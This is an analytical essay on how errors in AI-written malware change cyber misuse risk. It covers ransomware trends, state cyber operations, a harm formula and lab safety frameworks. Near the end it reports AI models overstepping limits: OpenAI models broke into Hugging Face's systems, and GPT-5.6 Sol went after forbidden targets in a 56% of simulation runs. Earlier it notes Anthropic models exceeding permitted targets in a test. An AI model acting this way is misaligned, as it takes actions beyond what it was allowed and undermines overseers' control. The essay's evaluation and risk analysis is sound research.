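Distrust seems to discourage victims from paying. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) connects a record-low payment rate in the second quarter with victims' growing awareness that paying can turn out badly. However, its examples involve broken promises rather than faulty code. In June 2026, attackers stole data belonging to customers of the company Klue, and somebody reportedly paid to have it deleted, but a separate criminal group then turned out to have samples. The drop in payments was clearest in cases of data theft alone, where no decryption key was involved and only 15% of victims paid.

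Other causes probably matter more than faulty encryption. More than two-thirds of the fall in Veeam's figures had already happened by 2022, before criminals had useful AI coding tools. Backups have also improved, and 66% of the organizations with encrypted data in the Sophos survey used them, up from 54% a year earlier. Payments can also collapse when attackers steal data without encrypting it, as the Cl0p gang's record shows. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in Cl0p's first mass data theft in 2021. In its latest campaign, Cl0p had named about 71 victims by late September, and GuidePoint has not confirmed any payments.

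Broken ransomware would have to be very common to change most victims' decisions. If 5% of programs lost the decryption keys and victims couldn't tell which ones, the company in the example above would still have a strong reason to pay. It would refuse only if it thought at least 60% of programs were faulty. Warnings that name a program, like those about VECT and Sicarii, have a much greater effect on that program's victims, but they give the victims of a reliable group no reason to refuse.

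An established group also has an incentive to keep only the promises that victims can check. Many advisers used to recommend paying LockBit because they thought it had too much to lose by breaking its word. When police took over its systems in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. A victim finds out within days if a key doesn't work, but nobody outside LockBit could tell whether it had deleted a file. Concern for reputation should therefore reduce errors in recovery code but do little for victims who pay to have stolen data deleted.

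### Newcomers with no reputation

Many ransomware brands don't last long enough to earn a reputation. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* that Check Point counted 117 brands claiming victims in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 in the second. Of these, 42 had no earlier known claims. One, Orova, appeared in July and listed 35 victims in August but only two in September. Police in Spain and Germany arrested three people, including a 16-year-old suspected operator, over another brand, KillSec.

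Public warnings may come too late to affect such a group. Almost four months passed between VECT's first advertisement and Check Point Research's analysis of its flaw, longer than Orova's whole known career up to September. The 107 brands outside the top ten listed an average of 13 or 14 victims each during the quarter, which gives researchers few cases to study. (These are the criminals' own claims, and groups often remove victims who pay.)

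Affiliates have even less to lose, because they can move to another brand. Researchers think many of LockBit's affiliates did this after the police operation and chose not to return. An affiliate may also not know that the program is broken, especially if its developers hand it to anyone who wants it, as VECT's did. The affiliate couldn't tell from a lack of payments, because even if 20% of victims pay when the software works, an affiliate who attacks five companies has a 33% chance of earning nothing. A victim who does pay discovers the fault only after the affiliate has the money.

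Errors that stop an attack early are a much bigger obstacle to newcomers, who often can't fix them. Unreliable tools therefore keep some newcomers from attacking at all, but those who get past these errors have little reason to care whether victims recover their data.

### States and the subversive trilemma

Governments usually want a hacking operation to stay secret and to affect a particular opponent. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, argues that these aims conflict with speed and large effects. He writes that hackers have to find a weakness in a system that someone else designed, exploit it without being noticed, and keep control until they get the result they want. If the victim discovers them too early, the operation usually fails, because the victim can delete the malware and repair the weakness.

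Maschmeyer compares operations on three variables: speed, intensity and control. Speed depends on the time from the start of preparations to the effect. Intensity combines how severe the effect is for each target with how many targets it reaches. Control covers the hacked system and the effects of hacking it. Improving one of the three tends to worsen the other two. Hackers who rush have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. If they attack more machines, more people have a chance to notice. Greater control requires longer preparation and usually a narrower attack.

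He tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine and attributes four of them to Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence.

| Operation | Preparation | Intensity | How much control the attackers had | Strategic value to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Severe, few targets | Staff restored the system within 20 hours | Negligible |
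| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Severe, many people | Staff restored power within 6 hours | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Potentially the most severe | The most damaging part failed, and power returned in 75 minutes | Negligible |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Moderate, by far the most targets | Widespread collateral damage | Significant |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Mild, few targets | The malware's spread stayed under control | Negligible |

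The last two rows are the best evidence for the theory. With BadRabbit, the attackers took twice as long as with NotPetya, reached far fewer machines and kept control. The 2016 power cut fits less easily, because the attackers prepared for longer than in any other case and still made a serious coding mistake. Maschmeyer counts it as support because they were also attempting more severe damage. But if both a rushed failure and a slow one fit the theory, five cases give little reason to prefer it to the simpler idea that ambitious attacks often fail.

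Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that Maschmeyer had overlooked several important factors when he concluded that cyber operations have limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that every operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trilemma, and that hacking becomes less attractive as a state's goals become more important and urgent.

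On Maschmeyer's account, a state that used untested AI-written code would gain speed and lose control. This should deter a government that wants to stay hidden. However, AI could reduce the months hackers spend studying a target and testing their tools. A state could then act faster without giving up control, and unreliable code would be less of an obstacle. Maschmeyer's cases all predate useful AI coding tools, so they can't show which effect is larger.

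### What it takes to keep a cyber weapon on target

A state that cares about collateral damage needs more than bug-free code. In their 2017 paper *Limiting the Undesired Impact of Cyber Weapons*, Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin say that to use a cyber weapon discriminately, the attacker must be able to direct it at chosen targets, and it must cause as little serious harm as possible to everyone else. They argue that past attacks, including Stuxnet and North Korea's attack on Sony, show that states can meet both conditions.

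To meet the first condition, the attacker needs enough information about the target for the weapon to recognize it on arrival. The weapon also has to be harmless if it ends up elsewhere, and it must not cause disruption just by spreading. According to the paper, Stuxnet would easily meet this standard and the Morris worm would fail it.

The second condition is harder, because computers depend on one another in ways that an outsider may not know about. A foreign ministry's mail server might also serve the health ministry, for example. An attack that only damages a computer could even do more collateral damage than one that destroys it, because other systems may cope with a dead connection but fail to detect wrong data from a damaged machine. Better code would not prevent collateral damage to systems that the attacker didn't know were connected to the target.

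Even a state that only wants information has a reason to avoid unreliable tools. If a badly made spying tool breaks a computer, the victim may take it for an attack and retaliate. Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Responsible Cyber Offense* that victims often can't tell spying from an attack until the hackers steal or damage something. Their essay applies to both, while *Limiting the Undesired Impact of Cyber Weapons* is mostly about destructive attacks. *A review of Bellovin/Landau/Lin's paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016), on the security researcher Dave Aitel's blog, criticized an early draft of that paper for putting spying and destructive tools in the same category.

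The essay calls on states to test their tools thoroughly on simulated networks, choose targets carefully and keep records of what their hackers do. It also recommends giving worms clear limits and a way for the operator to stop them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) published similar proposals for limiting civilian harm, including restricting a weapon to particular network addresses.

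Adams and colleagues write that "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm" in almost all cases, where "smarter" means that the worm examines its surroundings before acting. The claim may not hold for a worm run by a more capable language model. In a test where Anthropic's models were tempted to go beyond their permitted targets, the most skilled models were not the most careful.

### States that accept wide damage

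Some states don't behave as these proposals recommend. Adams and colleagues contrast two hacking campaigns discovered in 2020 and 2021. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian hackers gained access to thousands of organizations but shut off most of that access without using it. The hackers behind the Microsoft Exchange campaign, whom the US government identified as Chinese state operatives, installed backdoors on every vulnerable server they could find. They protected the backdoors with easily guessed passwords, which left tens of thousands of networks open to ransomware gangs. The weak passwords did little harm to the hackers' own spying, so the hackers had little reason to fix them.

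Maschmeyer's results also give a state some reason to tolerate wide damage. NotPetya was the least controlled of the five operations and the only one with significant strategic value. He regards its scale as a loss of control that had further drawbacks for Russia. But a government that mainly wanted to hurt Ukraine's economy could still have preferred NotPetya to the other four.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that governments sheltering criminals may not see a shared interest in limiting damage, but answer that reckless operations could still provoke retaliation or turn other countries against the state responsible. An essay in War on the Rocks, a foreign policy publication, argues that people may exaggerate the unintended consequences of state cyberattacks and that these effects may be temporary. If governments believe this, the threat of a backlash will restrain them less.

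States have still shown restraint more often than recklessness. A study from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, examined state cyber operations from 2000 to 2016 and found few aggressive attacks that sought a dramatic effect. However, the data end a year before the 2017 NotPetya attack. A single attack of that size can do more damage than years of restrained operations, so total harm can be high even if aggressive attacks are rare.

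### People who want destruction

Someone who wants to destroy as much as possible loses little when a tool behaves unpredictably. Losing the decryption keys doesn't matter to an attacker who never planned to restore the data, and neither does hitting unintended victims if any victim is acceptable. But the program still has to run, get into other people's machines and damage them.

Few of the people known to have carried out major attacks wanted indiscriminate destruction. Bellovin, Landau and Lin name the Chernobyl virus of 1998 and the Witty worm of 2004 as the first major cases of malware with a destructive payload, and think both were probably random vandalism. The Morris worm and SQL Slammer had no destructive payload. Extortionists, by contrast, named 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That exaggerates the difference, because extortionists advertise their victims, while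 a failed vandal usually leaves no public record. Nobody seems to have published a count of people who tried to cause indiscriminate destruction and failed.

Destructive attacks may be rare because few people want to carry them out, in which case better models won't add many attackers. But if many people have wanted to and couldn't write working code, better models could remove the main thing stopping them. The record of successful attacks is consistent with both explanations.

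### What cheap AI tools may do to the mix of attackers

The best current evidence of a change is that smaller groups account for more of the attacks. In Check Point's figures, the ten most active ransomware groups claimed 71% of listed victims in the first quarter of 2026 and 49% in the third. GuidePoint's separate count of active groups was 112 in the third quarter, up from 76 a year earlier. Neither firm's figures show that AI caused these changes, since police operations break up large groups, whose affiliates can start new ones with old tools. Coveware's figures also don't show a steady move toward solo criminals, whose share of its cases fell from 17% in the second quarter to 6% in the third.

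If less careful groups carry out a larger share of attacks, faulty ransomware can become more common even if nobody's code gets worse. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose the ten largest groups lose the victim's keys in 1% of their attacks, and everyone else loses them in 10%. With the first-quarter mix of attackers, 3.6% of all attacks would lose keys. With the third-quarter mix, 5.6% would. This example is simplified, since some groups outside the top ten are old and competent.

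The evidence is stronger that AI agents let one attacker reach many targets. Hinton cites a case from the security company GreyNoise of one attacker using hundreds of AI agents against a type of print-management server. The agents broke into at least 11 organizations in the first 26 seconds and 395 in total, across 48 countries. These figures exclude failed attempts, but when each attempt takes so little effort, a high failure rate matters less, and unreliable code deters attackers less.

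GuidePoint predicts that organizations once too small or obscure to be worth a human attacker's time will suffer more frequent losses. This is plausible, but the print-server case doesn't establish it, because breaking into a small organization is only part of the work of extorting money from it. Attackers already seem to be earning less per attempt. Trent reports that ransom payments fell by 8% in 2025 while claimed attacks rose by about 50%, so income per claimed attack fell by about 39%. Cheap tools could keep such attacks profitable by cutting costs, or they could attract so many competitors that income falls further.

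Coveware expects some groups that now only steal data to return to simpler, more disruptive methods, because payments to keep stolen data private have become so uncertain. If those methods include encryption, more victims will depend on criminals' code to recover their data, and some of the newest groups may never have tested that code.

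## What errors change in estimates of misuse risk

A simple estimate of misuse risk multiplies the number of attempted attacks by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the loss when it does. This leaves out the losses caused by attacks that fail, such as ransomware that loses its own keys or a botnet that knocks out the routers it was meant to recruit.

### Adding destructive failures to the estimate

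Expected harm is the average harm per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts. With a separate term for destructive failures, it is

harm = *N* × (*s* × *D* + *f* × *C*)

where *N* is the number of attempts, *s* is the share that work as intended and *D* is the average loss from each of those. A further share, *f*, fail destructively, with an average loss of *C*. The rest fail without hurting anyone.

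If the code always worked, the harm would be *N* × *D*. For a fixed number of attempts, errors therefore amplify harm when *s* × *D* + *f* × *C* is greater than *D*, or

*f* × *C* > (1 − *s*) × *D*

The left side is the harm that destructive failures cause, and the right side is the harm that working code would have caused in the failed attempts.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 20% of attempts work and do 1 unit of harm each, 5% fail destructively and do 3 units each, and the rest do no harm. The average attempt then does 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 units of harm, compared with 1 unit if the code always worked. Errors reduce harm in this example, even though a destructive failure does three times as much harm as a success. They would amplify harm only if each destructive failure did more than 16 units.

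The figure of 16 depends on the ratio of harmless to destructive failures. If *h* is the share of attempts that fail harmlessly, the condition becomes *C*/*D* > 1 + *h*/*f*. The example has 15 harmless failures for every destructive one, so a destructive failure has to be more than 16 times as bad as a success. The success rate of AI-written code isn't enough to work out the ratio of harmless to destructive failures.

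The ratio can change as attackers revise their code. If they mostly repair the errors that stop an attack and leave the ones that only hurt victims, the invented example develops like this:

| Works as intended | Fails harmlessly | Fails destructively | Harm per attempt | Destructive failures must exceed this for errors to amplify harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 5% | 0.35 | 16 |
| 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.85 | 6 |
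| 90% | 5% | 5% | 1.05 | 2 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | no errors left |

In the third row the errors amplify harm, because the attack is slightly more harmful than a flawless one. But the increase from 0.35 to 1.05 comes entirely from attacks that now work. Even when errors amplify harm, they may account for only a small part of the total harm.

### Counting the attempts

These calculations hold the number of attempts fixed. If AI adds 1,000 attempts that nobody would otherwise have made, they cause 350 units of harm at the original error rates. That is 650 units less than working code would have caused, but the public is still worse off than if the attempts had never been made.

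Some of those attackers would have attacked anyway. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 would have used a ready-made tool that did an average of 0.5 units of harm per attempt. They would have done 300 units of harm without AI, so AI added 50. If 800 would have used the tool, AI reduced harm by 50 units. Whether AI increases or reduces harm therefore depends on what these people would have done without it, which is very hard to observe.

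The best public figures on the number of attackers are counts of accounts. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (about two-thirds) had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. One account can make many attempts or none, and the figure leaves out everyone Anthropic missed and everyone who used another company's model. It shows that *N* isn't tiny, but the value of *N* can't be calculated from it.

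An estimate may also understate risk if it counts only skilled attackers on the grounds that the others will fail. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic's analysis of real-world misuse, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) question the traditional assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how much risk that attacker poses. The formula gives another reason to count unskilled attackers, because an unskilled attacker has a low *s* but may have a higher *f* than a professional who tests everything.

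### Rare failures with enormous losses

A single value for *C* can mislead because destructive failures range from one ruined laptop to a worldwide outbreak. Suppose a unit of harm is $100,000, and one attempt in 100,000 (an invented frequency) goes wrong on the scale of NotPetya and costs $10 billion, or 100,000 units. This raises the average harm per attempt by one unit, from 0.35 to 1.35. Unreliable code would then do more harm on average than working code that always did 1 unit, even though almost every attempt had the same result as before.

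Someone who watched 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of seeing no such disaster, and would then probably estimate the average at about 0.35. But by a standard rule of thumb, *n* attempts without a disaster exclude, with 95% confidence, only disaster rates above about 3/*n*. For 1,000 attempts that limit is 0.3%, and a rate that high would add 300 units to the average. The same record is therefore compatible with both an average of 0.35 and one of about 300.

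This is a reason to be cautious about averages, but it doesn't show that bugs cause the worst outcomes, since NotPetya's spreading code worked. If flawless code had the same one-in-100,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster, its average harm would rise from 1 to 2 units, and the unreliable code, at 1.35, would again be less harmful. Errors amplify harm through rare disasters only to the extent that they make those disasters more likely or more costly.

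Shared mistakes can make total harm more variable without changing the average. Suppose 1,000 attackers each have an independent 5% chance of a destructive failure that does 3 units of harm. About 50 will fail, doing roughly 150 units of harm in total. Now suppose they all use the same program, which has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that makes every attack fail destructively. The average is still 150 units, but there is a 95% chance of zero and a 5% chance of 3,000. VECT was closer to the second case, because every copy had the same nonce error and anyone on a large criminal forum could get a key. The same could be true of attackers who ask the same popular model for the same piece of code.

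### A damage model for the worst worm

When researchers can't estimate a rare loss from past cases, they can estimate it from assumptions. Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson did this in their 2004 paper *A Worst-Case Worm*, which estimated how much the most damaging worm they thought plausible would cost the United States. Their hypothetical worm attacked common Windows services and carried a highly destructive payload. Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, explained that Weaver and Paxson wanted a figure that could guide how much society should spend on defenses.

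The model multiplies the number of infected machines by an average loss per machine. Weaver and Paxson assumed about 50 million infections. For each machine, they included repair work and lost working time, plus some chance of lost data and of damaged hardware. They left out indirect losses, such as losses to businesses that depend on an infected company. A total of $50 billion works out to about $1,000 per machine.

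Readers who disagree with an assumption can change it and see how the damage estimate changes. An error that kept the worm off four-fifths of the machines would reduce the damage to $10 billion, about what NotPetya reportedly cost. The worm could fail on 98% of its potential victims and still do $1 billion of damage. An error that made more data unrecoverable would raise the loss per machine.

The critics disagreed about whether the estimate was too high or too low. According to Bekker, the worm researcher Stuart Staniford withdrew from the project because he thought it was too low. A contributor to the network operators' mailing list NANOG thought it might be too high (*Worst cast worm damage estimates*). He pointed out that some people rebuilt their Windows computers a few times a year anyway, so companies had perhaps already budgeted for the work that a worm would cause.

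His point is fair for an isolated infection but much weaker for 50 million at once. A company that can rebuild five computers a day needs one day to recover from five infections and 200 working days to recover from 1,000. The loss per machine should therefore rise with the number of infected machines, which a constant average of $1,000 doesn't capture.

The same mailing list post shows why past outbreaks don't settle the matter. It quotes loss estimates from mi2g, a firm it calls "well known (but not necessarily well respected)", including $37.1 billion for Sobig and $8.8 billion for the Love Bug. Sobig was an email worm that didn't wipe its victims' computers, yet mi2g's figure for it is almost four times the usual estimate for NotPetya, which did wipe them. Either the two estimates measure very different things or at least one is badly wrong. A value of *C* fitted to such data would depend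 mostly on whose estimates the analyst trusted.

### OpenAI's thresholds and the end of reassurance

A threat model is an explicit account of who might attack, by what means, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm would result. AI companies use threat models to decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards, and their threat models for cyberattacks mainly cover attacks that work.

OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that until then "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to release. Unreliability was a reasonable source of reassurance about the harms the framework covers, because OpenAI counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Weaver and Paxson's worst-case worm, at $50 billion, would fall short of that economic threshold, and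 NotPetya would fall far short. Unreliability offered much less reassurance about smaller losses, which a novice with faulty ransomware could easily cause.

OpenAI has two thresholds for cyber capability. A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can produce working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software, and treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers might achieve. This is sensible for estimating *s* for a skilled attacker, but it provides little information about *f* for an unskilled one.

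The models' limitations disappeared quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a second test from newer flaws, and Astra clearly beat its predecessor on that too. OpenAI based its case for releasing Astra on safeguards rather than on the model's weaknesses.

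OpenAI says those safeguards have to cover malicious users and a model that takes unauthorized actions on its own. It doesn't separately discuss an attacker who gets the model's help and then does more damage than planned. The omission matters less because a refusal prevents an attack whether it would have worked or gone wrong. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If real requests resembled the tests, about 79% fewer would get through with Astra than with Sol, which would reduce both terms of the formula equally.

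Real attackers can rephrase a request or go to another model, so the true reduction is probably smaller. Safeguards can also have hidden errors. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in an automated filter that protects against chemical and biological weapons. A similar unnoticed gap in a cyber filter would undermine an estimate of *N*.

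### Where unintended damage fits

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a much lower threshold. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The definition does not require the attacker to have intended the damage, so a worm that got out of control would count.

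When OpenAI describes the individual risks, it includes "attacks or accidents" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only attacks for cyber. This may just be a drafting choice, since laboratory accidents are a familiar danger and accidental cyber disasters are not. Even so, someone using the list would see a reminder to consider unintended harm for those weapons but not for cyber.

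OpenAI treats reliability as a sign of danger in its cyber tiers, listing "consistency in operations to scale damage or avoid discovery" among the examples for the middle of three tiers. This is right for the *s* × *D* term, because a consistent model helps attackers more. It could mislead if evaluators put an erratic model in a lower tier and concluded that its users would do little damage. The $1 billion threshold also makes most destructive failures irrelevant to this framework. Losing one company's decryption keys would cause far less damage than that, and ten thousand such losses would count as separate incidents. The errors that matter at this scale are those in code that spreads or that hits a system many organizations share.

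The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no entry for cyber misuse. Its four entries cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and handles other misuse under its usage rules. Faulty ransomware clearly falls under the usage rules, but it is less clear whether a runaway worm that disabled power and hospitals in many countries would.

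In its policy, Anthropic says that an early safety case for misaligned AI may "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is merely plausible. OpenAI once had the same kind of reassurance. None of the four entries deals with an attacker who does more damage than planned.

GovAI's pilot survey on worms avoided the problem by asking experts about the chance of an attack costing at least $10 billion, which includes accidents. However, the answers depend on whether respondents thought of accidents, and a single probability doesn't show how much of it they assigned to worms that do more than their creators want.

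In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to revise its Preparedness Framework to better reflect future models and where they operate. Adding accidents to the cyber category would be a small change to the text, but estimating their probability would take much more work.

### What evaluators could measure

Evaluators could start by recording what happens in failed runs. After each attempt on a simulated network, they could check whether the systems still work, whether anyone could restore the data, and whether the model touched anything outside its target. They would then have separate rates for harmless and destructive failures.

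Estimating *f* this way is affordable for many tasks. If the true rate is 5%, an evaluator needs about 1,800 runs to measure it to within one percentage point. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution to AISI's hardened network cost $50 in computing, and at that price 1,800 runs would cost about $90,000. Finding a one-in-100,000 failure the same way would take hundreds of thousands of runs and cost many millions of dollars, so repeated testing is impractical for failures that rare.

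OpenAI has already measured one kind of failure, overreach, separately. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it built a simulation with very hard or impossible tasks and tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra is the more capable model, so greater capability doesn't necessarily lead to more overreach. OpenAI built the simulation to study how its models behave when OpenAI itself uses them. Evaluators could use the same design to study what happens when an attacker gives a model vague instructions and doesn't check the results.

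The choice of tester should depend on what evaluators want to measure. A specialist with a large budget is the right person to find a model's highest success rate, but a novice who accepts the first answer is better for measuring how often an attack goes wrong unnoticed. Such tests need disposable networks with no outside connection. Evaluators should publish the rates without describing the mistakes in a way that helps attackers fix them.

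None of this provides a value for *C*. Testing on a simulated network can show that a worm ignores its limits, but not how many hospitals use the software it attacks. Estimating *C* requires a damage model like Weaver and Paxson's, with assumptions that others can check.

Another serious objection to recording failures at all is that almost any failed attack does some damage if an evaluator looks hard enough, even if it only forces someone to restart a computer. Counting all of these failures as destructive would inflate *f*, and combining that rate with a value of *C* taken from famous disasters would inflate the estimate even more. With the invented numbers, raising *f* from 5% to 30% and *C* from 3 to 100 would increase the estimate from 0.35 to 30.2 units per attempt.

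Evaluators can fix this by matching each kind of failure with its own loss. They would count a crash that delays someone by an hour as an hour lost, and permanent data loss as the cost of replacing the data. They can also report common failures separately from rare disasters, so that a guess about the disasters doesn't outweigh the measurements. The estimate will still be rough, but leaving out the second term sets *f* × *C* to zero, and the losses of VECT's and JADEPUFFER's victims show that it isn't zero.

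### What incident reports leave out

Using the formula requires information from both AI companies and the companies that restore victims' systems. AI companies see who asks for help with an attack but often don't see what the attack did, while the companies that restore systems see the damage but rarely know how many similar attacks failed or whether a model wrote the code.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They help show how people misuse a model, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from selected cases. If an attack ended because Anthropic closed the account, the case also doesn't show what the code would have done.

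Incident reports would be much more useful for estimating harm if they recorded whether the data was recoverable, with or without the attacker's key, whether the victim seems to have been the intended target, and whether AI authorship is confirmed or only inferred. OpenAI already investigates the root cause, scope and impact of safety incidents, so it could add these details for attacks that involve its own models without creating an entirely new process.

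More reporting will raise the number of known destructive failures even if the true rate stays the same. Analysts would need to know how many organizations were reporting each year before interpreting an increase as a change in attackers' behavior.

### Recovery plans that don't depend on the attacker

Victims don't need precise values for *f* and *C* to prepare. Suppose a company without backups has a 3% chance each year of a ransomware attack, would lose $1 million if it couldn't recover its data, and would face a $400,000 ransom. If attackers' keys always worked, it would pay, and its expected loss would be $12,000 a year. If only half of the keys worked, paying would still be its best option, but the average attack would cost $900,000 because half the time it would pay and still lose the data. Its expected loss would rise to $27,000 a year.

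Backups that reliably survived an attack would therefore be worth more than twice as much to this company if attackers were careless. This comparison ignores downtime and stolen data, which backups don't prevent. By contrast, a recovery plan that includes paying the ransom as a last resort is least dependable against the attackers who make the most mistakes.

The plan also has to work when many machines fail at once. A company that tests its backups by restoring one server learns whether the copies are good, but not how long it would take to restore 1,000 machines at the same time. After a worm, its suppliers and outside repair firms might be busy with the same problem. The company would also need to reach its backups and recovery instructions without the network, which may be overloaded, as it was during the Morris worm.
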